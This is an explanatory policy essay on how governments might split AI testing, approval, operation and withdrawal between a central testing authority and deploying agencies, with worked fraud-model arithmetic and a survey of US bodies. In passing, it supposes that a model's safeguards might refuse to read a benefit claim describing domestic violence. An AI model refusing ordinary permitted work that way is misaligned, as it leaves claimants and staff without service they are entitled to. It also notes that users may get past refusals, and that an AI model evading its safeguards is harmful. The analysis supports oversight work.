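# Central testing and local deployment of high-consequence AI in government

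## What is divided between the centre and the units

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort benefit claims, read licence plates, answer questions from the public and propose military targets. Someone has to check that each system works before people depend on it. Each department can test the systems it buys, or one office can test them for every department. Some governments are moving towards a mixture, in which a central testing authority sets the test standards for AI across the government, or across one large department, and runs or supervises the tests. The agencies, offices and military units that use the systems, called deploying units, decide how to use them and answer for the results.

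A common shorthand for this arrangement is "centralised testing, decentralised execution". It is not the name of an official programme, but some proposals and projects come close to it. In 2022 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a plan for a federal testbed that would examine the AI models agencies buy to serve the public and write a "report card" on each. More recently, the trade outlet MeriTalk reported that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreed to supply tools and guidance for the tests that the General Services Administration runs on advanced models before agencies adopt them.

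### High-consequence AI

The division of work matters most for high-consequence AI, meaning AI whose errors could cause death, serious injury, loss of rights or liberty, or major damage to security. It matters less for a chatbot that guides visitors around a national park, whose errors would do fairly little harm. "High-consequence AI" is a descriptive term with no legal force, unlike "high-impact AI", which is a category in US federal civilian rules.

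*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems in state hands, includes a case from each of three fields where the use of AI is plainly high-consequence. In welfare, it covers SlimmeCheck, which the city of Amsterdam built to pick out applications for investigation. An error there can delay or deny money that somebody needs for rent. In police identification, it covers Flock Safety's licence plate readers, where a misread plate can send officers after the wrong driver. In military targeting, it covers Lavender, an Israeli system whose operators did not check its outputs against the army's own definitions of a military target. The US Department of War has since launched a project in the same field, "Agent Network" (June 2026), in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

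Suppose ten agencies pay ten different benefits, and all use the same model to flag claims for fraud investigation. The model scores each claim, and any claim that scores above a threshold goes to an investigator, which may delay payment. Testing the model separately at each agency would repeat much of the work. But if all ten agencies rely on a single test, and that test misses a fault such as high scores for anyone who has moved house twice in a year, then honest claimants who have moved that often will face investigation and possibly late payment at all ten. This is a shared failure, meaning a fault that reaches many deploying units at once because they all relied on the same system or the same test.

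### Five powers

In the fraud case, being in charge of AI testing involves at least five powers, and a government can give each of them to a different body.

The first is setting the test standard, the written rule for what testers measure, how they measure it, and what result is good enough. A standard for the fraud model might require that it flag no more than two honest claims in every hundred, on a sample of past claims from all ten agencies. Writing that standard involves some contestable choices. The model could meet the limit overall while flagging ten in every hundred among claimants who filled in the form in their second language, and a tester who follows the standard would have no reason to check for this.

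Running the test is a separate job, and the test can be central or local. A central test is run once, by or for the central testing authority, and several deploying units rely on the result. A deploying unit runs its own local test, using its own data and staff under its own working conditions. Instead of running the central test itself, the central testing authority can use delegation, which means letting another body, such as a private laboratory, carry out tests or give approvals on behalf of the authority that holds the legal power.

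Testing is also easy to confuse with checking paperwork about tests. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes safety testing, capability testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), which produce evidence about what a model does, from audit and certification, which check an existing claim. An auditor who confirms that a vendor followed the test standard has not tested the model. The same survey found thirty provisions that place a duty to evaluate on a national authority. Another twenty-three create institutes, toolkits or reporting cycles without imposing a mechanism on anyone, so a government can evidently have a testing institute without having settled who must test.

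The next step is approval, the formal decision that a system may be used for a stated purpose, made by an official who accepts the remaining risk. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, separate this decision from testing, which produces data, and evaluation, which is the judgement of that data against stated criteria. The decision to field a system also takes into account operational need, cost and schedule, and typically belongs to an authority outside the test organisation. This division seems right for civilian agencies too. A tester can establish that the fraud model wrongly flags two honest claims in a hundred. Whether that error rate is acceptable given the money recovered depends on how long an investigation takes and how badly the claimants need the payment, and whoever decides ought to be accountable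 for both the money and the effect on claimants. The same applies to a waiver, a recorded decision to use a system without meeting one or more requirements, because it is an approval with a known gap. A government has to settle whether the approving official may grant one alone.

Agencies operate the system day to day, which means choosing the threshold, assigning investigators, and telling claimants why their money is late. People overlook how much of the system's effect on claimants depends on this work after the central test.

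The last power to assign is the power to order a system withdrawn. Any one of the ten agencies can stop using the fraud model, but if the fault lies in the model itself, all ten have to hear about it, believe it and act, and an agency with a backlog may be reluctant. *From Democracies to Autocracies* treats Flock's plate readers, a collection of separate deployments in private hands, as the most fragmented system in its comparison, and warns that scattered systems are harder to dismantle collectively when nobody can make the decision centrally. It also counts centralisation as a danger, because concentrated authority over a system suits authoritarian uses. A central power to stop a system is less worrying in that respect than a central power to run one, but someone has to be responsible for it.

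The table shows where the five powers sit under the two pure arrangements and under the mixture.

| Power | Full centralisation | Full decentralisation | Mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the test standard | Central body | Each deploying unit | Central testing authority |
| Running the test | Central body | Each deploying unit | Central testing authority for the central test; deploying unit for the local test |
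| Approving use | Central body | Each deploying unit | An official in the deploying unit |
| Operating the system | Central body, as a service to all | Each deploying unit | Deploying unit |
| Ordering withdrawal | Central body | Each deploying unit, for itself only | Deploying unit for its own use; a central body for all units at once |

The right-hand column is an ideal type, and real governments depart from it, most often over approval and withdrawal. It is weakest between the second and third rows. If agency officials treat a pass in the central test as permission to proceed, the centre has in effect approved the system without the knowledge of local conditions that approval requires and without accepting the risk.

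### A model and the system around it

How much a pass means depends on what the testers examined. A model is the trained component that turns an input into an output, such as a claim into a score or an image into a label. A system includes the model, the software around it, the data that reach it, and the people who read its outputs and act on them. AI agents are models that use tools to pursue a goal over many steps. Richard and colleagues describe them at three levels: the model, the agent (the model with its memory and tools), and the deployed system of agents, operators and organisation. Some faults appear only at the third level, so tests of the parts do not find them.

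Sources define "testing" and "evaluation" differently. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in Government* (2025), from the British government's digital office, uses "testing" for the whole technical system and "evaluation" for the model. Richard and colleagues use "testing" for collecting data and "evaluation" for judging the data. An official who hears that a product "passed evaluation" should ask which meaning is intended.

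Weapons testers have made a similar distinction for decades. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that the US Air Force divides its work into developmental testing, which checks components and technical specifications, and operational testing, which measures whether a system can accomplish its mission with representative users in realistic conditions. Traditionally, an aircraft had to pass the first before it entered the second, and went back if it failed. The National Academies committee concluded that this sequence does not work for AI, because a deployed model is certain to meet conditions absent from its training data and needs repeated testing and retraining. In the committee's simplest example, a model mislabels an object it has never seen, which is harmless in a demonstration but grave if the label feeds a targeting decision. AI systems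 still need to be tested with real users, even if the traditional sequence no longer applies.

The fraud model shows that a sound test result does not guarantee a sound system. Suppose the central test finds that the model flags 80 of every 100 fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 2 of every 100 honest ones. Assume, generously, that both rates hold at every agency. At the first agency, 5% of claims are fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, the model flags 400 of the 500 fraudulent ones and 190 of the 9,500 honest ones, so about a third of the people under investigation (190 of 590) did nothing wrong. At the second agency, only 0.5% of claims are fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, the model flags 40 of the 50 fraudulent ones and 199 of the 9,950 honest ones, so about five out of six people under investigation are honest. Although the error rates are the same, an investigator at the second agency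 who trusts a flag as much as a colleague at the first does will treat many innocent people as suspects.

In practice the rates would also change. The Institute for Progress cites research on medical AI that detected collapsed lungs with high accuracy at one clinical site but did worse at a second, where the patients had different demographics.

Staff are part of the system too. Agencies often justify using a fallible model on the grounds that a person reviews its output, but a tester who looks only at the model has to assume that the review works. Will (2026) reported in October that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department considered keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" due to cuts. If one of the ten agencies loses half its investigators, the model's score on the central test stays the same, but the human review that made that score acceptable becomes weaker.

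Central bodies still tend to begin with models, because they can test a model in a laboratory but not a benefits office. For example, Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the new platform from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology grades models' performance in selected areas. Such grades are useful, but they cover only one component of a deployed system, and they go out of date. A new model version is an obvious retest trigger, meaning a change or event after which an earlier test result no longer counts. Richard and colleagues point out a less obvious trigger, which is that an agent that keeps memories between sessions can gradually become different from the one testers examined, even if nobody has declared a change.

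### Where "decentralised execution" comes from

The second half of the slogan is borrowed from the US Air Force, and Hinote (2009) traces its history in *Centralized Control and Decentralized Execution*. In North Africa during the Second World War, the Allies divided their aircraft among several organisations with separate chains of command. This made them less effective against the German air force, and they lost many soldiers to air attack. In response, an American field manual of July 1943 required central control of air power, in capital letters, and contained nothing in favour of decentralisation. The Air Force's first basic doctrine, in 1953, paired central direction with "decentralized control". By 1971 Air Force leaders had watched President Johnson involve himself in the tactical details of the air war in Vietnam, and they strengthened the decentralised half. The familiar wording,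 "centralized control, decentralized execution", dates from 1975.

The U.S. Air Force's formula was "centralized control and decentralized execution" until 2021, when its basic doctrine publication, *AFDP 1*, replaced it with "centralized command, distributed control, and decentralized execution". Hostage and Broadwell (2014) had already used the three-part formula in *Resilient Command and Control*. According to Coleman (2023), in *Distributed Control*, the Air Force changed the wording because it conflated command, which is authority, with control, which is telling forces what to do. The old wording implied that the commander should keep both, which left units without direction if an enemy cut their communications.

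The doctrine has a serious defect as a guide to AI testing, because every part of it concerns the command of operations. In *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, Mulgund defines centralised command as deciding on, approving and directing operations, distributed control as planning and coordination by subordinate headquarters, and decentralised execution as carrying out the resulting orders with some freedom over tactics. One commander is in charge of all three. In the mixed arrangement for AI, the central testing authority produces evidence about a model but commands nobody, and each agency decides whether to use the model. An agency with no investigators to spare, or one where five flags in six would be wrong, may turn down a model that passed the central test. "Execution" is a poor word for the agencies' role, since it suggests that they carry out a decision the centre has already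 made.

The reason for centralising also differs. Hinote attributes it partly to the scarcity of aircraft, since demand for them is high and there would be little need for the doctrine if they were plentiful. Test reports are not scarce in this way, because ten agencies can read the same report at once, while an aircraft can be over only one sector at a time.

*Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (Galey, 2026), by an Air Force major, offers a closer parallel. It argues that a military force should share information closely but leave decisions to local units. Its best example is the Battle of Britain, in which radar stations and observers gave all of Fighter Command a common picture of incoming raids, and local sector stations decided when to send up fighters without waiting for London. The mixed arrangement is roughly the same, with test results in place of the radar picture. However,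 the radar picture showed a raid in progress, whereas a test report describes a model under conditions that may differ from the reader's own. Galey also warns that headquarters that can observe everything come to feel obliged to decide everything. A testing authority that holds every agency's results could gradually start approving systems for the same reason.

The Air Force's history offers a better precedent for central testing than its doctrine does. According to the National Academies committee, the Air Force gathered its aircraft and missile testing into a single Test Center in 1951 to standardise methods, keep up with the number of new aircraft and reduce an unacceptable accident rate. That decision settled who should produce the evidence on an aircraft but left open who would command it in war.

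## Deciding what to centralise

A government can centralise the testing of AI without centralising everything else, because it can give each of the five powers to a different body, as the Air Force does with its aircraft. The usual arguments for centralising are good for some of the powers and weak for others.

### What a central tester offers

The most practical argument for centralising testing is that few people know how to test AI. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a report by a National Academies committee, describes a "dearth" of such expertise in the Air Force and Space Force. The committee did not expect the two services to build a big enough workforce within five years, and several speakers told it that nobody had a count of who had the skills. If ten benefit agencies each hired one tester, they would compete for the same few candidates,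 and each recruit would work alone. The committee proposed a single senior official with authority over AI testing in both services, but also proposed placing some trained testers in operational units. Scarcity is a good reason to recruit and train testers centrally, but a weaker reason to keep them at the centre afterwards.

Central testing also avoids repeated work. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a paper from the American defence think tank CNAS, recommends that the Defense Department (now styled the Department of War) give its testers and contractors common simulation tools so that they stop building their own. However, some work that looks repeated provides a second opinion.

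A common test makes the scores of different models comparable. If one agency tests vendor A's model on its own claims and another tests vendor B's model on different claims, a higher score could reflect a better model or easier claims. A common test also lets officials check whether a vendor's new version is worse than the old one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* lists this among the uses of a shared store of results.

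Bargaining power is a less convincing argument for a central tester, because agencies can gain it by buying together and still do their own testing. A vendor can refuse to explain its model to one small agency more easily than to ten that jointly insist on the same disclosure clause. CNAS wants contracts to make vendors disclose how they designed a system, partly because testers may otherwise not know that a product contains AI.

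The last argument is that a central tester has less reason to hurry. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of a space station component, while managers still said that safety came first. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the case to show how schedule pressure can override an organisation's stated priorities. A benefit agency with a backlog and a savings target is under similar pressure, while a central tester has no claims to clear. But a central tester may face other pressures. The Institute for Progress suggested that its federal testbed could draw staff from the General Services Administration's AI Center of Excellence, whose mission was to speed up the adoption of AI.

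### What the agencies would lose

Agencies know their own claimants and staff, and they can often act faster than a central office with a backlog. The National Academies committee heard of an AI component whose testing stalled because flight tests of the aircraft carrying it were late. The committee warned the Air Force against letting AI tests be "held hostage" in this way.

The committee's main example of a faster approach was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Instead of writing new military requirements, Maven's staff searched existing ones for needs that a commercial algorithm could meet. They tested each model in a laboratory and in live flights. There was no formal performance requirement, so the staff and the users had to agree that a model worked well enough under operational conditions, compared with the existing methods. The committee conceded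 that this flexibility can make specifications too broad and lead to a contract for something other than what the users need.

Responsibility is also clearer when one body does everything. An agency that tests, buys and runs its own fraud model has nobody else to blame when honest claimants lose their rent money. If a central body does the testing, the agency can say that the model passed, and the tester can say that it never approved the use. A government that divides the work this way has to write down who accepts the risk.

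Agencies that test in different ways will probably make different mistakes. Similarly, in the American debate over whether to appoint a single director of national intelligence, a sceptic quoted in Kellogg Insight's *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (2008) wanted to keep "a certain amount of competition and independence". The value of that independence can partly be calculated.

### One test or ten

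Suppose the fraud model has one serious defect, such as giving high scores to anyone who has moved house twice in a year, and each test has a 5% chance of missing it. An agency that finds the defect does not deploy the model.

If the ten agencies test separately and their results are independent, the chance that all ten find the defect is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. That leaves a 40% chance that at least one agency deploys the defective model. The chance that all ten deploy it is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. With one central test, the chance that any agency deploys it falls to 5%, but if one does, all ten do. The expected number of agencies affected is 0.5 in both cases.

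A central test that is no better than a local one leaves the average number of failures unchanged, but replaces fairly common small failures with rare large ones. Ten failures at once are often worse than ten at different times. Somebody who claims three benefits could lose all three in the same month, and the appeal tribunals would receive every agency's mistakes together. But people are more likely to notice a fault at ten agencies than at one, where it might go on for years.

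A better central test also lowers the average number of agencies affected. If pooled expertise brings the miss rate down to 1%, the expected number falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If harm is proportional to the number of agencies affected, the central test is clearly preferable. But suppose harm grows with the square of that number, so that ten agencies affected at once is a hundred times as bad as one. Then the expected harm is 1.0 with the central test (0.01 × 100) and about 0.73 with ten separate tests, and the central test has to miss the defect less than about 0.7% of the time for its expected harm to be lower. The square is an arbitrary choice, but it shows that a central tester may need to be much better than the agencies to justify the concentration of risk.

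Sharing test results reduces the risk of deploying a defective model more than centralising the tests does. If the agencies test independently before anyone deploys, and all ten stop when any one of them finds the defect, it gets through only when every test misses it. Two tests are enough to do better than a central test that misses the defect 1% of the time. If each misses it 5% of the time, both miss it 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The drawback is false alarms, so someone has to check an alarm before it stops all ten agencies. If each test also wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, stopping everyone after any failure will block a sound model about 10% of the time with two tests and 40% of the time with ten.

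All this depends on the tests being independent, and often they won't be. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on one flight because mechanics had left the same seals off each. The extra engines were there in case one failed, but they couldn't protect against a mistake repeated on all of them. Dulac and colleagues add that duplication does little to prevent software-related accidents, since most begin with a misunderstanding of what the program should do. Ten agencies that use the vendor's sample data, or follow the same incomplete standard, could all miss the defect for the same reason.

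Suppose there is a 4% chance that a shared blind spot makes every test miss the defect, and that independent errors bring each test's total miss rate to the same 5%. With ten separate tests, the defect now gets into all ten agencies about 4% of the time, which is hardly better than the 5% with one central test. Sharing findings does not help in these cases, because no agency has found the defect.

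| Arrangement, given that the model has the defect | Chance that at least one agency deploys it | Chance that all ten do | Expected number of agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent tests | 40% | About 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5 |
| One central test that misses 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.5 |
| One central test that misses 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |
| Two independent tests, findings shared | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.025 |
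| Ten independent tests, findings shared | Almost nil | Almost nil | Almost nil |
| Ten tests with a 4% common blind spot | About 14% | 4% | 0.5 |
| The same ten tests, findings shared | 4% | 4% | 0.4 |

The size of the common blind spot matters more than anything else in the table, but the 4% used for it is invented. A government can reduce the real figure by giving the second test to people who use different data and did not write the standard, which helps much more than paying ten agencies to repeat the central test.

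### Uniform rules and local differences

The arithmetic treats the agencies as identical, but they differ. The economist Wallace Oates dealt with differences between places in his 1972 decentralisation theorem. The theorem applies to a public service that benefits only the residents of the area that provides it, and that costs the same whether local or central government provides it. Letting each local government provide the amount that best suits its own residents is then always at least as efficient as having the centre provide any one uniform amount everywhere.

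At the first agency in the previous section's example, the model caught 400 fraudulent claims and wrongly flagged 190 honest ones out of 10,000. At the second, it caught 40 and wrongly flagged 199 out of the same number. If catching a fraudulent claim is worth $1,000 and investigating an honest claimant costs $300 in staff time and hardship, the first agency gains $343,000 by using the model and the second loses $19,700. Requiring both agencies to use it yields $323,300, banning it yields nothing, and letting each agency decide yields $343,000 because only the first would use it.

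There are two reasons to doubt that a central office would order the first agency to use the model and the second not to, even though a well-informed office could. According to Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, central officials rarely know enough about each place, and even when they do, political pressure for equal treatment makes it hard to treat places differently. Both reasons seem to apply to AI. A minister would find it awkward to explain why the government lets one agency use a fraud model but forbids another to use it.

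AI testing does not meet the theorem's other conditions. Central and local provision do not cost the same, because one good test of a model can serve ten agencies for little more than the cost of serving one. A test that one agency buys also benefits the others. Suppose a more thorough test costs $100,000 and would spare each of the ten agencies $30,000 of expected harm. No agency would buy it alone, although it would spare them $300,000 in total. Economists call such effects on others spillovers, and Oates's theory predicts that local governments will spend too little where spillovers exist.

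A government can also centralise the funding of a test and leave an agency to run it. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) explain in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* that Oates proposed matching grants, in which the centre pays a share of the local cost, and the share rises with the spillover. Nine tenths of the thorough test's benefit goes to other agencies, so the centre could pay nine tenths of the bill. The agency that runs the test would then pay $10,000 for a benefit of $30,000, and the other nine agencies would read its report.

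Where no such grant exists, the choice depends on the strength of the spillovers. Agrawal and colleagues describe a model by Besley and Coate (2003) in which two communities want different amounts of a service. When spillovers are weak, local provision is better because the gain from fitting each community outweighs the loss from underspending. When they are strong, central provision is better. However, *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"* (2007) shows that stronger spillovers can sometimes narrow the gap between the two, because residents gain more from their neighbours' spending if local governments spend more than the centre would. Besley and Coate's result is still a good rough guide for AI testing, since finding a defect in a shared model helps everybody who uses it, while the right threshold for one agency's claims is of little use to anyone else.

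### Whether the agencies could coordinate by themselves

Supporters of centralisation often say that agencies need to act together and therefore need somebody in charge. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, tested this reasoning with a mathematical model of a company that has two divisions. Each division loses profit if its decision does not suit local conditions, and loses more if the two divisions' decisions differ. For the first division the loss is

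(d₁ − θ₁)² + δ(d₁ − d₂)²

where θ₁ is the decision that would suit its conditions best, d₁ and d₂ are the decisions that the two divisions actually take, and δ measures how much coordination matters. Each manager knows only the conditions in their own division. Each also gives a weight λ to their own division's profit and 1 − λ to the other's, so a manager with λ = ½ is impartial and one with λ = 1 is completely selfish. Managers can describe their conditions however they like, and nobody can check.

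Under centralisation, both managers report to a headquarters that makes both decisions and cares about total profit. Under decentralisation, the managers talk to each other and then decide separately. Headquarters does not necessarily do better, even when δ is large. As coordination becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions and imposes a compromise. The managers anticipate this and exaggerate how unusual their divisions are, so headquarters learns less from them. Managers who decide for themselves, by contrast, become more truthful with each other, because a mismatch would hurt them both.

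Biased managers still tell headquarters more than they tell each other, but the difference approaches zero as coordination becomes more important (as δ grows). If λ, which measures how strongly managers favour their own divisions, is below 17/28 (about 0.61), decentralisation does better however much coordination matters. Centralisation does better only when coordination matters a good deal and managers strongly favour their own divisions.

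Government agencies may well be biased enough to cross the threshold. An agency that keeps the savings from a fraud model while claimants bear the delays probably has a λ well above ½, although the value can't be read from an organisation chart. The finding about exaggeration looks more useful than the exact threshold. An agency that wants to escape a common limit on wrongly flagged claims has good reason to tell the central office that its claimants are unusual. If many agencies say this, the central office may not believe one whose claimants really are different.

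An agency can support what it tells the central testing authority with evidence, for example by sending it a thousand past claims to run the model on. The mathematical results about unverifiable statements then no longer apply. This is a reason to give the authority access to local data, whoever makes the final decision.

The lighter alternative is a forum. In 1923 Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, set up a General Technical Committee where engineers from the company's divisions exchanged information. Division managers kept full control of their divisions, and Sloan later called the committee "the mildest kind of organization". Alonso and colleagues cite it as evidence that companies can coordinate without central control. A council of agency testers could work the same way, provided its members are willing to admit their failures to one another.

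### Fast failures and puzzling ones

Some failures happen too fast for a committee to respond. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984) and restates the argument in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*. He started from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Four things went wrong there, three of which had happened before, and the operators could have handled any of them separately. Together they produced misleading readings. The operators responded as they had been trained to, which made matters worse, and over half the reactor core melted.

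Perrow blames two properties of the system. It was complex, meaning its parts could interact in ways nobody had foreseen. It was also tightly coupled, meaning trouble in one part spread quickly to others, with no slack to absorb it. A tightly coupled system needs central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But only the operators close to a strange failure can work out what is happening, so a complex system also needs local control. Perrow thought it difficult and perhaps impossible to arrange both at once, and managers of risky systems generally erred on the side of central control.

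Perrow's chart of organisations classes welfare agencies as complex but loosely coupled. Ten agencies with ten different programs fit that description, but sharing a model couples them more tightly because a faulty update can reach all ten at the same time. A central office that receives figures from every agency is best placed to notice that complaints have risen everywhere at once, though it may take a caseworker who reads the files to see that the people complaining have all recently moved house.

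Where possible, Perrow would redesign the system so that the dilemma does not arise. Here that could be as simple as giving each update to one agency a fortnight before the rest.

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist, was more hopeful about combining the two kinds of control. His *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987) uses examples from air traffic control and NASA to argue that an organisation can centralise training and assumptions and then leave decisions to its staff. Staff who have learned to look for the same dangers will respond in compatible ways without waiting for orders. For AI, the centre would teach agency staff to recognise a failing model and trust them to act.

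Dulac and colleagues are not persuaded, because the air traffic control and peacetime aircraft carriers that Weick's school studied are fairly simple and loosely coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, and a carrier can usually delay a landing. In a tightly coupled system, sensible local decisions can combine to cause a disaster. Their example is the Zeebrugge ferry accident, in which people made decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable without knowing how their choices affected one another's.

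They also observe that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may stop a landing but may not order one. This is a useful model for AI, because this kind of local freedom is safe when people can use it only to be more cautious. The analogy is limited, though, because stopping a landing in peacetime does little harm, while turning off an AI system may endanger a unit that relies on it to detect incoming missiles.

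The shared-failure calculation suggests a further problem with Weick's answer. Staff who have learned the same assumptions tend to overlook the same things, which increases the common blind spot. Shared training makes people's responses to known faults more consistent, but is a poor way to find unknown faults.

### Two American proposals

Two proposals show how hard it is to centralise testing while still suiting each test to local use. The Institute for Progress proposed housing its testbed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Agencies would send NIST a packet describing each model's purpose, its training data and the people it affects. A team including engineers, lawyers and anthropologists would then design a test for that model. The agency would receive a report card with the results, likely malfunctions and advice on monitoring. NIST would have no power to block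 the model.

The plan expressly rejects uniform tests and metrics, on the grounds that models differ too much in their uses and effects. This addresses Oates's worry about uniformity, but it loses much of the comparability that makes a central test attractive. Designing each test from scratch also takes so much expert time that a team cannot examine many models. If the report card is specific to one agency's purpose and claimants, the other nine agencies have less reason to rely on it.

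The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a benchmarking hub for the Defense Department. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and measures for comparing models. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would keep a central repository of benchmarks and results, and vendors would have to take part in benchmarking before they could win a contract. A team in that office would try to make the models misbehave. Besides this common core, the memo proposes separate benchmarks for particular missions and regions, such as the Indo-Pacific and European commands, and further benchmarking after deployment. It also recommends testing people and AI working together, citing a programme in which test pilots took control from an AI flying agent too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

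This two-layer design is the better of the two designs for systems that many units share, but its budget looks too small. The memo requests $10 million on top of an existing $10 million for testing and research, and notes that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions. A shared benchmark also leaves every unit with the same blind spot, and vendors who know its contents can tune their models to it. The National Academies committee raised a further problem with any fixed requirement: the Air Force might discard a system for missing one narrowly defined target, even if it performed better than expected.

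### A rule for each power

Government should centralise the parts of the test standard that would be the same in every agency. These include the method for measuring wrongly flagged claims and a duty to report the results separately for different groups of claimants. Agencies should set the limits that depend on local costs. They should also be free to test for things the standard omits, because that freedom is the main protection against a gap in the standard.

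When several agencies use the same model, a central tester should run the test if it is much better at finding defects than they are, or if most of them could not test at all. Some of the money saved should pay for a second test by people independent of the first testers. If a test depends mainly on one agency's data or staff, that agency should run it.

Approval should stay with the deploying unit as long as the unit and the people it serves bear most of the consequences. The case for a central decision is stronger when a use harms people whom the approving official does not answer to. If one agency's fraud flags automatically stop payments at nine other agencies, an official at that agency should not be able to approve that alone.

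Agencies should nearly always operate AI systems locally. The exception is a system that works only if every unit runs it in the same way, and even then the agencies may be able to agree on common settings. Before taking over its operation, a government should ask whether the agencies have tried to agree and, if they failed, why.

Both individual agencies and a central body should be able to withdraw the AI from use. Any agency should be able to stop its own use at once, without permission, unless stopping is itself dangerous, in which case it needs a fallback prepared in advance. The central body should be able to stop use at all ten agencies when the fault lies in the shared model and would spread faster than they could agree on what to do. It should not have the power to make them restart. Once the fault is fixed, each agency should decide for itself whether to resume use.

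## How governments divide the work now

Governments use the word "testing" for two different jobs. In pre-release testing, officials examine a model before its developer releases it, mostly to learn whether it could help somebody break into computer networks or build a weapon. In testing for use, they examine a system that a government office wants to adopt, to learn whether it does the office's work well enough. A fraud-detection model could be useless to a hacker and still flag five honest claimants for every dishonest one. When a minister announces that the government tests AI before deployment, a benefit agency needs to know which kind of testing the minister means.

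### American civilian agencies

CAISI, the closest thing American civilian agencies have to a central testing authority, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. The change followed an order of 29 September in which President Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the order defines the new term as covering the same technologies as the old one, so the centre's subject is unchanged.

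The centre is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main government contact for testing. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and helps industry write voluntary standards. Most of this work is pre-release testing, and all of it depends on the developers' consent.

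The first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from 2024, when the centre was called the US AI Safety Institute. They gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. NIST also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov. Staff from other parts of government can join the tests through a task force that the centre convenes. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

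Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This makes sense for pre-release testing, because a model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it, and a determined user may find a way past the refusal. But it limits what a benefit agency can learn from the results, because the agency will buy the model with its safeguards on. Those safeguards might, for instance, make the model refuse to read a claim that describes domestic violence.

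Agencies may have trouble seeing the results in any case. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a US senator, raised reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In November the Associated Press reported that publication had stopped (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Agencies can't rely on findings they haven't seen, so unless the centre shares them privately, its evaluations no longer serve as central tests.

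It still publishes guidance on how to test. On 24 November it opened a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until 22 February. "Uplift" is how much access to a model changes what a person can do.

The centre's most useful agreement for agencies is probably the one it signed with the General Services Administration (GSA) in March 2026. GSA buys goods and services for the rest of the government and runs USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try out and adopt generative AI. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre helps GSA and its partner agencies develop ways to evaluate performance, security and functionality in users' actual work. The two bodies also intend to produce guidelines for assessing AI before deployment, and tools for agencies to measure its performance afterwards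 "in line with their distinct missions and operations".

This is testing for use, and the division of work is close to the mixed arrangement. The centre supplies the methods, GSA provides the shared platform, and each agency measures how well a model does that agency's work. The memorandum offers help, and an agency that ignores the guidelines breaks no rule. A separate memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, does require agencies to test their high-impact AI before they use it.

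Agencies decide for themselves whether to approve or withdraw a model, but in practice GSA could also withdraw one by removing it from USAi. Every agency that used the model through the platform would presumably lose it at once, while an agency that had bought it separately would keep it. Running a shared platform can therefore give the operator some power to withdraw a system from all the platform's users, even where no rule grants that power.

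Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* credits the centre with some of the best technical staff in Washington, but points out that nobody in the federal government or at the leading AI companies has a legal duty to listen to them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill that the House science committee took up in June, would write the centre's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but would not oblige any agency to act on its findings. A more ambitious draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the centre license private organisations to audit AI models. The leading developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, but could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

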